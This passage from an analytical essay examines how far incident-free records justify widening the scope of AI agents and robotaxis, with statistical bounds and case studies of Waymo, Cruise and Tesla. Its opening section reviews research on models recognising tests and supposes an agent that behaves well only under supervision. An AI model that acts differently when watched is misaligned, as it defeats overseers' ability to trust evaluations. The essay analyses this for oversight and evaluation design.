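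Lack of opportunity is easier to recognise. An agent with read-only access to a database has no chance to delete records wrongly, even over 50,000 runs. If it could reach payment credentials in only 20 of those runs, the upper bound on how often it would take them when it can is 14%. An operator who knows what the agent could reach can correct for this by counting only the runs that gave it the opportunity.

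The effect of observation is harder to correct for, because the operator doesn't know what the agent can tell about its situation. If an unsafe agent recognises a fraction *r* of the pilot runs as supervised and behaves well in all of them, only the other 1 − *r* test how it would behave unsupervised. The upper bound on the incident rate for unsupervised work becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *r*)). With 3,000 runs and *r* at 99%, it is 10%. If every run contains the same cue, such as an instruction that mentions a human reviewer, *r* could be 100% and the record would give no bound.

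*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models can recognise tests. The researchers showed 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. Each model's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

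These scores depend on how researchers ask. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate a score by up to eight points, and that results varied with which model had written the real conversations. Their data came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. They regard their method as giving an upper bound on recognition, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly.

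A model may also represent the difference between tests and real use internally without mentioning it. *Probing* studies look for this by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that such a classifier could tell the two apart. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found the same in all six openly available models they examined. When they gave the models prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would show it. An operator who searches the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested could therefore miss most of the cases where the agent recognizes a test.

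*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it. Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared continuations of a model's reasoning with and without a sentence suggesting that the prompt was a test. Sentences about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.94 percentage points, while sentences about a test of ability raised it by 0.77 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Even the larger effect is uncertain, because the comparison excluded continuations that mentioned testing later on, and applied this exclusion differently to the two groups.

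Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem altered the models' internal activity instead and found effects that differed between models in size and direction. Li and colleagues also mention that a model might behave worse in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

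There is good evidence that models can often recognise tests, and some evidence that this changes what they do. A difference of four percentage points in refusals would be a modest correction. If a model refused 50% of requests when it mentioned a test and 46% when it didn't, it would comply about 8% more often in the second case. But we can learn little about rare, serious misuse from an average like this. A model that abused its access once in 10,000 unsupervised runs, and never under supervision, would hardly affect the refusal rate in any of these experiments. The experiments don't show that such models exist, but they can't rule them out.

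It is also unclear how much of this evidence applies to a pilot with real customers. The retailer's agent receives genuine requests, so it may find nothing that looks like a test. The relevant cue there is supervision, such as a message telling the agent that staff have approved its draft. When the retailer drops the approval step, the agent loses that cue and gains the power to pay at the same time. The retailer could find out whether the cue matters by removing the messages first, while staff continue to check every refund out of the agent's sight.

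## Whether a record in one setting carries over to another

Hiding the approval messages would change only one thing about the refund agent's work, but most expansions change much more. A retailer adds shops and new kinds of request, and a taxi operator adds motorways, night driving or another city. The fourth premise of the argument from a quiet record is that the new scope resembles the old one in whatever respects cause incidents. To check this premise, someone has to list the situations in each scope, how often each comes up, and how often the system fails in it.

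### The mix of situations

Let *w* be the share of runs that fall in one kind of situation, and *p* the incident rate in that situation. Then

incident rate in a scope = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. A change in the shares can raise this total even if every *p* stays the same, as happened when the office agent's staff gave it more complicated tasks.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has entered 30,000 invoices in its company's own currency without a wrong payment. The upper bound on its incident rate for that work is 0.01%. The company now wants it to handle foreign-currency invoices too, which would make up 5% of the total. If the agent had processed *n*₁ domestic and *n*₂ foreign invoices, the chance of a quiet record would be

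(1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂

When *n*₂ is zero, the second factor equals 1 whatever *p*₂ is. An agent that gets every foreign invoice right would have produced the same record as one that gets every foreign invoice wrong, so the record can't be used to tell which kind of agent this is.

Every record leaves out countless situations, but the 0.01% bound still holds for the old scope. A situation that never came up in 30,000 tasks is probably rare there, making up at most about 0.01% of the work, so the agent could fail at it every time without raising the overall failure rate much. When the new scope makes that situation common, the same weakness could raise the rate a lot.

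With 5% of the tasks unseen, the record alone is consistent with an error rate as high as 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5%. Another million domestic invoices would still leave that figure at about 5%. Nobody expects a competent agent to get every foreign invoice wrong, but the reasons for that expectation come from outside the record.

A fairly small trial greatly lowers the total bound. If the agent handles 300 foreign invoices without an incident, the bound for foreign invoices falls to 1%, and the total to 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%. But the company can't have 95% confidence in this total, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that both hold is about 90%. Using 97.5% bounds for each part brings the overall confidence back to 95% and raises the total to 0.073%.

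Treating both records as one gives a tighter bound. The chance that all 30,300 tasks pass without a failure is about e^−(30,000*p*₁ + 300*p*₂), which is at least 5% only if 30,000*p*₁ + 300*p*₂ is at most 3. Within that limit, the overall rate is highest when all the failures are in foreign invoices, with *p*₂ at 1% and *p*₁ at zero, which gives an upper bound of 0.05% with the full 95% confidence. In general, when every situation has had a reasonable number of runs, the upper bound is three times the largest value of *w*/*n*, where *w* is a situation's share of the new work and *n* is its number of runs in the record. The bound therefore depends on the situation with the least testing relative to its share of the work. If the record has the same mix as the new scope, *w*/*n* is the same for every situation and the formula reduces to the rule of three.

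| Quiet trials with foreign invoices | Upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.05% |
| 1,580 | 0.0095% |

After about 1,580 trials on foreign invoices, more of them stop helping because domestic invoices become the limit. All these figures depend on the forecast that foreign invoices will make up 5% of the work. If the share turns out to be 10%, the 0.05% becomes 0.1%.

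Somebody also has to decide what counts as one kind of situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divided the operational design domain by weather and light to assess a program that detects objects in road images. The program found 65% of the 24,650 people in the test set. It found 65% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The foggy cases were less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affected the overall figure, but a car that moved to a foggy coast would encounter them often.

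Finer categories reveal more but leave less evidence in each. Five out of 22 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and the range would be wider still if several of those people appeared in the same images. Only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the program missed it. Labels can be wrong too: when Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the program's apparent performance in fog improved. They suggest either keeping a system out of poorly tested conditions or collecting more data there. (A missed person in one image isn't an incident, since a car takes many images and has other sensors.)

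A change of scope can also make each incident worse without making incidents more frequent. To account for this, one multiplies each term in the sum by the average harm of an incident in that situation. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's file once in 2,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks a day. With read access, the mistake produces a puzzling answer that wastes $2 of staff time. With write access, the agent changes the wrong account, which costs $500 to fix. The expected loss rises from $1 a day to $250, although the agent is as accurate as before. The company may never have counted the earlier mistakes as incidents, in which case its record was spotless. Mistakes also become more harmful when a user moves an email agent from a test inbox to a real one, or when a car with a familiar fault moves to a faster road, because a car has almost seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles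 per hour as at 25.

### When the new setting is probably no worse

Processing three hundred trial invoices is far easier than driving hundreds of millions of miles in a new city. Engineers often have good reasons to think that a new setting is no harder than the old one, and want the old record to count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much it should count. Their calculation for a car with updated software applies equally to an unchanged car that moves from City A to City B.

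The assessor is again 90% confident that the car meets the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, this time in City A. The company again wants 95% confidence that the car at least matches human drivers, this time in City B. If the assessor is 80% confident that City B is no worse than City A, the least favorable prior has three possibilities:

| City A | City B | Starting probability |
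|---|---|---|
| Exactly meets the goal | Exactly meets the goal | 70% |
| Slightly worse than human drivers | Slightly worse than human drivers | 10% |
| Almost perfect | Slightly worse than human drivers | 20% |

Let *A* and *B* be the miles without a death in each city, ε the goal and *p* the human death rate. The confidence that the car is safe enough in City B is then very nearly

0.7e^(−ε(*A*+*B*)) ÷ [0.7e^(−ε(*A*+*B*)) + 0.1e^(−*p*(*A*+*B*)) + 0.2e^(−*pB*)]

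The last term doesn't contain *A*, because an almost perfect car would practically never kill anyone in City A however far it drove. If the assessor is 99% confident that City B is no worse, the three starting probabilities become 89%, 10% and 1%. Solving for *B* gives the driving needed in the new city:

| Miles without a death in City A | Miles needed in City B, if 99% sure it is no worse | If 80% sure |
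|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 360 million | none | 161 million |
| 10 billion | none | 258 million |
| 50 billion | 362 million | 662 million |

At first, miles driven without a death in City A reduce the driving needed in City B, because they make it less likely that the car is too dangerous in both cities. That possibility is nearly ruled out by 360 million miles. Further miles without a death mainly help distinguish a car that meets its goal in City A from one that is almost perfect there. A car exactly at the goal should have about five deaths in 50 billion miles, with only a 0.4% chance of none. A record of no deaths over that distance therefore makes the almost perfect car more likely, and in this prior that car is always too dangerous in City B. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

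There is no obvious reason why near perfection in one city should make a car dangerous in another. The result arises because 80% confidence that City B is no worse doesn't specify what happens in the other 20%. An assessor who thinks a nearly perfect car would probably also do well elsewhere can add that belief, but then has to defend it. In any case, no robotaxi fleet has driven anywhere near 10 billion miles. The more practical result, in the 80% column, is that no record from City A, however long, reduces the driving needed in City B by more than about 33 million miles. To give the old record more weight, an assessor needs better reasons to think the cities are alike, which come from studying the cities.

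Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied a similar method to one car in one city, moving from winter to summer. They counted driving scenarios instead of miles, and asked how confident an assessor could be that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor therefore has a direct belief about summer, unlike in the City B example. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car does no worse in summer than in winter.

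They justify the 90% by the share of scenarios that are adverse, such as those with rain or poor visibility. That share is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. If the car failed only in adverse scenarios, and in the same fraction of them each season, its summer failure rate would be 64% of its winter rate. But this reasoning works only if the adverse scenarios include whatever makes the car fail. If low sun or crowds of cyclists cause more trouble than rain, summer could be worse. The two percentages make the belief plausible, but they don't imply 90% specifically.

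Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 incident-free summer scenarios give 84.4% confidence with no winter record. Adding an earlier record of incident-free winter scenarios raises confidence to about 89.9% at 1,000 scenarios, after which it levels off. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly an eighth as many.

The paper is short and omits its proof, and its confidence figures look too high. Suppose the assessor gives a 70% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in both seasons, and 10% to each of three other cases:

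- the rate is just over 1 in 1,000 in both seasons;
- it is just over 1 in 1,000 in winter and 1 in 10,000 in summer;
- the car never fails in winter but fails just over once per 1,000 scenarios in summer.

These beliefs meet every condition in the model. After 1,000 quiet winter scenarios and 200 quiet summer ones, they give a confidence of only 85%, so 89.9% can't be a guaranteed minimum. About 425 quiet summer scenarios with no winter record would guarantee the same 85%, so the 1,000 winter scenarios replace at most about 225 summer ones. The estimate of 120 may therefore be roughly right, but an operator shouldn't use it as a conversion rate. It also depends on one set of beliefs and would change if any of them did.

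### Stopped school buses

Three failures of Waymo's robotaxis illustrate these distinctions. In each case, the company had a long driving record, and we can ask how much of it involved the situation that went wrong.

On 17 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. The news media had reported that a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Partly because of that mileage, the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

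In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that a software release dated 20 August had introduced the fault. Its cars had long had features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, but the release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus and drove on when their software determined that they were blocking it. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known case to 22 September.

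If that account is right, the 100 million miles contained no evidence about this fault, because the cars had driven them with earlier software. The relevant record was about a week old. Even for the earlier software, total mileage was a poor measure of exposure, since most miles involve no school bus. NHTSA seems to have recognised this. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent in December, it asked Waymo for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the *n* for this situation.

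Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions from the fault, though police and other authorities had issued 12 citations. The correction did not end the violations. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. There was no crash. The new software had stopped the car correctly and a person had then sent it on, so a record of the software alone would not have shown the danger.

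In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The problem continued, but the correction may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the correction, and almost a year passed between the correction and the inquiry, so equal numbers of incidents before and after would mean that the monthly rate had fallen considerably, even allowing for school holidays.

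Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That period is about eight months, but it includes the summer, when few school buses run. Citations also miss some violations, including the first known one from September 2025, which Waymo's own monitoring found. Suppose the cars met 2,000 stopped buses in that time and half of any violations led to a citation. The upper bound on the violation rate would then be 3 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or about one violation in 330 encounters. A proper calculation would need the real number of encounters.

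### Flooded roads

The flooding fault was much older. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and driving systems dating back to March 2022. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026).

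Four years of driving had therefore not led Waymo to correct the fault. Deep water on a fast road is rare, so a fleet can drive a very long way without meeting it. Even many encounters might come from only a few storms. If a company expands into places with more sudden floods, the fault matters in a larger share of its driving. Its mileage in dry cities does not bound the failure rate in water.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This lowers *w*, the share of driving that involves floods, and leaves *p* unchanged. It is a sensible first step because a company can take it within hours. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May. But the restriction works only if the company can predict where floods will occur.

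AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that later that month, a sudden storm flooded Atlanta streets before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory. One car needed recovery and a few others were held up. One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. Remote staff had to reverse it out of the water twice. Some of this happened in a car park and on city streets, which the restrictions on faster roads may not have covered. Waymo said that weather alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, for which there would be no weather alert.

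### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had some freeway experience before it offered freeway rides widely. Dent reports that it began in Phoenix in 2024, with employees as the first passengers and paying riders later. It expanded freeway driving in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This experience is a much better basis for expansion than city miles alone, because the cars had already merged, changed lanes and driven at high speed on freeways.

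A freeway record without incidents might reveal little about how cars handle roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and entered planned construction zones. Suppose a car meets a closed ramp once every 50,000 freeway miles. A million miles without an incident would then include only 20 closures, and the upper bound on the chance of driving into one would be 14%. The five events on one day also suggest that the closures, or the cars' responses to them, were far from independent.

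Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A list of planned closures helps a car that is about to take the wrong ramp, but it may do little for one already on the freeway that swerves to avoid something else. The term "construction zone" covered at least two situations, and evidence that Waymo had dealt with one did not show that it had dealt with the other.

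Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and addressed the causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one, which reduces the harm from errors the first two measures fail to prevent. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June, so the corrected system's freeway record was at most nine days old. California's freeway ban followed in November, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

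## How robotaxi records have been used to justify expansion

Companies and regulators had to decide on expansions like Waymo's move onto freeways before anyone knew about these faults, and the safety record was often the main evidence the public could see. Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have each presented such a record while seeking or announcing a larger service. The records differ greatly in length, and even more in how much outsiders can check.

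### Cruise

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission gave General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise the state's first permit to charge for driverless rides. Cruise could run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets at up to 30 mph, between 10 pm and 6 am, but not in heavy rain, fog or smoke. In December, Cruise applied to carry paying passengers throughout the city at all hours, at up to 35 mph.

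A month before it applied to expand, Cruise (2022) announced that it had driven 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents". By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one major incident every 167,000 miles. The record also depends on what Cruise considered major. In June 2022, a speeding car hit a driverless Cruise car that had stopped partway through a left turn. People in both cars received treatment for what the crash report called allegedly minor injuries.

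Cruise (2023) then published a fuller account of its first million driverless miles, completed by February. Its cars had been in 36 collisions, one with a reported injury. The company compared this with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving that university researchers had recorded in San Francisco. It claimed 54% fewer collisions, 92% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. It said this performance made it more committed than ever to expanding nationwide and worldwide. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* later revised the three figures to 65%, 94% and 74%.

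Thirty-six collisions are enough to support the first claim, a 54% reduction. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 25 to 50 collisions per million miles, while the claimed reduction implies a human rate of about 78. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference if Cruise counted the same kinds of contact for its cars and for human drivers. The other claims are weaker because they depend on the company's judgement of who contributed most to a collision and which collisions might have hurt somebody. One reported injury in a million miles gives an upper bound of 4.74 injuries per million miles.

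The million miles provided almost no evidence about severe harm. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the San Francisco streets it uses have 0.39 crashes per million miles that involve a serious injury or death. A fleet with exactly that rate would have a 68% chance of finishing its first million miles without such a crash. Cruise acknowledged that its record was only beginning to gain statistical power.

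On 10 August 2023, the commission approved the expansion. Ionescu (2023) reported in *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* that the 3–1 vote came after six and a half hours of public comment and also allowed Waymo to expand. The commission added no limits of its own on Cruise's hours, area or number of cars.

Formally, the decision did not depend on the safety record. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission's rules contained no thresholds for past performance. Staff checked whether Cruise's plan for protecting passengers was complete and reasonable, and left the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to assess the car's technical ability. But the commission also called the record encouraging, because Cruise had reported "just 5 collisions" under its permit since June 2022, none with injuries. That count covered only one of the permits Cruise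 was driving under, and the resolution did not give the mileage. An appendix to the resolution describes the left-turn crash, after which people received medical treatment.

San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They wanted Cruise to stay out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to add cars in fixed steps. They knew from emergency calls of 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of 2022, most by Cruise. They also described cars blocking buses, running over a fire hose and obstructing a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The commission agreed that such events were hazardous and said near misses might be early signs of serious harm, but it dismissed the city's examples as anecdotes that did not justify changing the decision.

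The city had also calculated that Cruise's injury-crash rate was well above that of human drivers, based on four injury crashes in an estimated 790,000 miles. The commission replied that so few miles introduced "an unacceptably high degree of statistical error", and that a safety driver had been present in three of the four crashes. Both points were fair, and four crashes over that distance are compatible with a rate anywhere from 1.4 to 13 per million miles. But the objection about mileage also applied to the five collisions without injuries, which the commission found encouraging. The commission required much stronger evidence from those who wanted to delay the expansion than from Cruise.

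On 2 October, 53 days after the vote, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites findings that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the crash. Under the commission's rules, the DMV's action automatically suspended the authority Cruise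 had gained in August.

Cars very rarely encounter a person who has just been thrown in front of them, so Cruise's mileage provided hardly any evidence of what its cars would do in that situation. The crash might not have counted against the company in its "primary contributor" figure, because another vehicle hit the person first.

The crash does not, by itself, show that Cruise's cars caused serious injuries more often than human drivers do. GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024) reports that the company's cars had driven up to 5 million driverless miles in total by late October 2023. Based on Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and Teoh and colleagues' data contain two for Cruise.

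Cruise's record on more frequent kinds of crash looks worse. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 of its driverless crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. They couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish suitable mileage data. Assuming about 5 million miles, the rate would be about 8 per million miles, compared with 2.4 for human drivers in the San Francisco urban area and 1.6 for Waymo's cars there. This comparison is rough because the mileage is approximate, a few of the crashes happened in other cities, and the human figure includes quiet suburbs. But it suggests that a regulator with full mileage and crash reports might have seen a problem in the ordinary crashes before the severe one happened.

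### Tesla

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles. It compares this rate with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes.

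That comparison is probably unfair to Tesla. The 500,000-mile figure is the average distance per crash, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, when 10.5 million vehicles were involved in 5.9 million police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. The second figure is the right comparison because a fleet's record includes each of its own vehicles that crashes.

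Companies also have to report many minor bumps that an ordinary driver would not. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the industry's reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 were, or might have been, worth reporting to the police. If that held for Tesla, about two of its nine crashes would count, or 4 per million miles, which is almost exactly the human rate in their study. But federal regulators raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so a larger share of Tesla's crashes probably qualified. If all nine did, the rate would be 18 per million miles, more than four times the human rate. Tesla redacted most of the descriptions that outsiders would need to tell which crashes qualified.

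Tesla's robotaxi record is not a good argument for expansion. It is too short to show that the cars, even with monitors on board, were better than human drivers, and the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Tesla's executives nevertheless said on an earnings call that the service would reach seven more markets in the first half of 2026.

By September 2026, Tesla was also carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Soha (2026), a Vietnamese news site, described eight Cybercab crashes in federal data published that November. Four involved driverless robotaxis moving at less than 5 mph, and nobody was hurt. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. The driverless cars had been operating in low-speed city driving and had little opportunity to crash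 at high speed, so their record doesn't show that they handle speed better than the test cars.

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that the service was expanding into two northern suburbs of Austin and that Cybercabs would start in Miami on 12 December. Tesla didn't say how many of the miles were supervised, or whether they included testing before paid rides began.

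Suppose nobody died in those 10 million miles. The upper bound would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, while the American rate over the past decade or so has been roughly 1.1 to 1.4. A fleet ten times as deadly as the average driver would have about a 30% chance of getting that far without a death. The bound for driving without a monitor depends on the share that Tesla has not disclosed:

| Share of miles without supervision | Unsupervised miles | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
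|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 million | 30 |
| 50% | 5 million | 60 |
| 10% | 1 million | 300 |

For ordinary crashes, though, 10 million miles could be very informative. At the human rate in the IIHS study, the fleet would have had about 41 police-reportable crashes over that distance. If Tesla had only 20, the 95% range would be 12 to 31, clearly below the human figure. The company may therefore have driven enough to show whether its cars crash less often than people do. Outsiders can't tell without mileage for each mode of operation and readable descriptions of the crashes.

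Tesla justified one of its smaller decisions more specifically. When the company extended its Austin hours from 10 pm to 11 pm, Elon Musk said it could not go later because it was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). As with stopped school buses, encounters are the useful thing to count, so Tesla could track how often its cars meet small animals after dark and expand when the cars handle these encounters reliably.

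### Waymo's record on crashes and injuries

Waymo's record is far longer. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

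The human rates in these comparisons exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. That paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (2025). Its first author, Kris Kusano, oversees safety data research at Waymo, so although peer review helps, a check by people outside the company would be stronger evidence.

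The IIHS study is such a check, although it relies on Waymo's published mileage. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, which described 977 incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, that occurred while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

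This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The human rate is an average weighted by where people drive, which differs from where Waymo drives. Weighting it by Waymo's mileage in each city instead gives a reduction of about 67%.

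The results vary more by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The human figure for San Francisco covers a wide urban area, while Waymo's cars concentrated on denser streets, so the benchmark may understate the human rate on those streets. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes and is very weak evidence. Three crashes with cyclists were also too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers at avoiding such crashes.

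Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. They included doubtful cases, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. The injury rate is also a less reliable measure of how well the cars drive, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This is still a real benefit if the cars replace other traffic.

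The conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes holds even in a comparison deliberately biased against Waymo. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles includes every crash with a reported injury, while the IIHS rate for human drivers, 1.49, includes only those in police records. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The two figures cover different years and are not a proper comparison, but only a very large error in the benchmark would reverse the result.

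Other improvements in the record are easier to exaggerate. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop must come from the higher reporting threshold introduced in June 2025. If the new rules excluded the same share of crashes as the IIHS researchers did, they alone would have cut the rate from 57 to about 13.

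### Why deaths remain uncertain

The 271.3 million miles support much stronger claims about common outcomes than about rare ones. The expected numbers below estimate how many of each outcome human drivers would have had over that distance. The first three come from Waymo's benchmarks. The number for deaths comes from the 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. The last column treats those benchmarks as exact.

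| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's count | What the count supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | At least 80% fewer |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | At least 78% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | At least 87% fewer |
| Crash with a death | 6 | At least 2 | At most 5% more |

The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes from before July 2026. One was a San Francisco collision that involved at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, and the other killed a motorcyclist who had hit a Waymo in Arizona. If these were the only two, Waymo's fatal crash rate was about a third of the human rate. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, so the result falls just short of 95% confidence. If the count is missing one fatal crash, the comparable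 figure is the chance of three or fewer, which is 15%.

This calculation uses the IIHS human rate of 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the usual national figure because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only city streets. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses a rough human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to match. RAND's figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths. With two fatal crashes, the required distance grows to about 630 million miles at Koopman's rate, but only 286 million at the IIHS rate. A third fatal crash involving a Waymo, in Dallas in August, came after the period in the table. Counting it would raise the distance at the IIHS rate to about 350 million miles.

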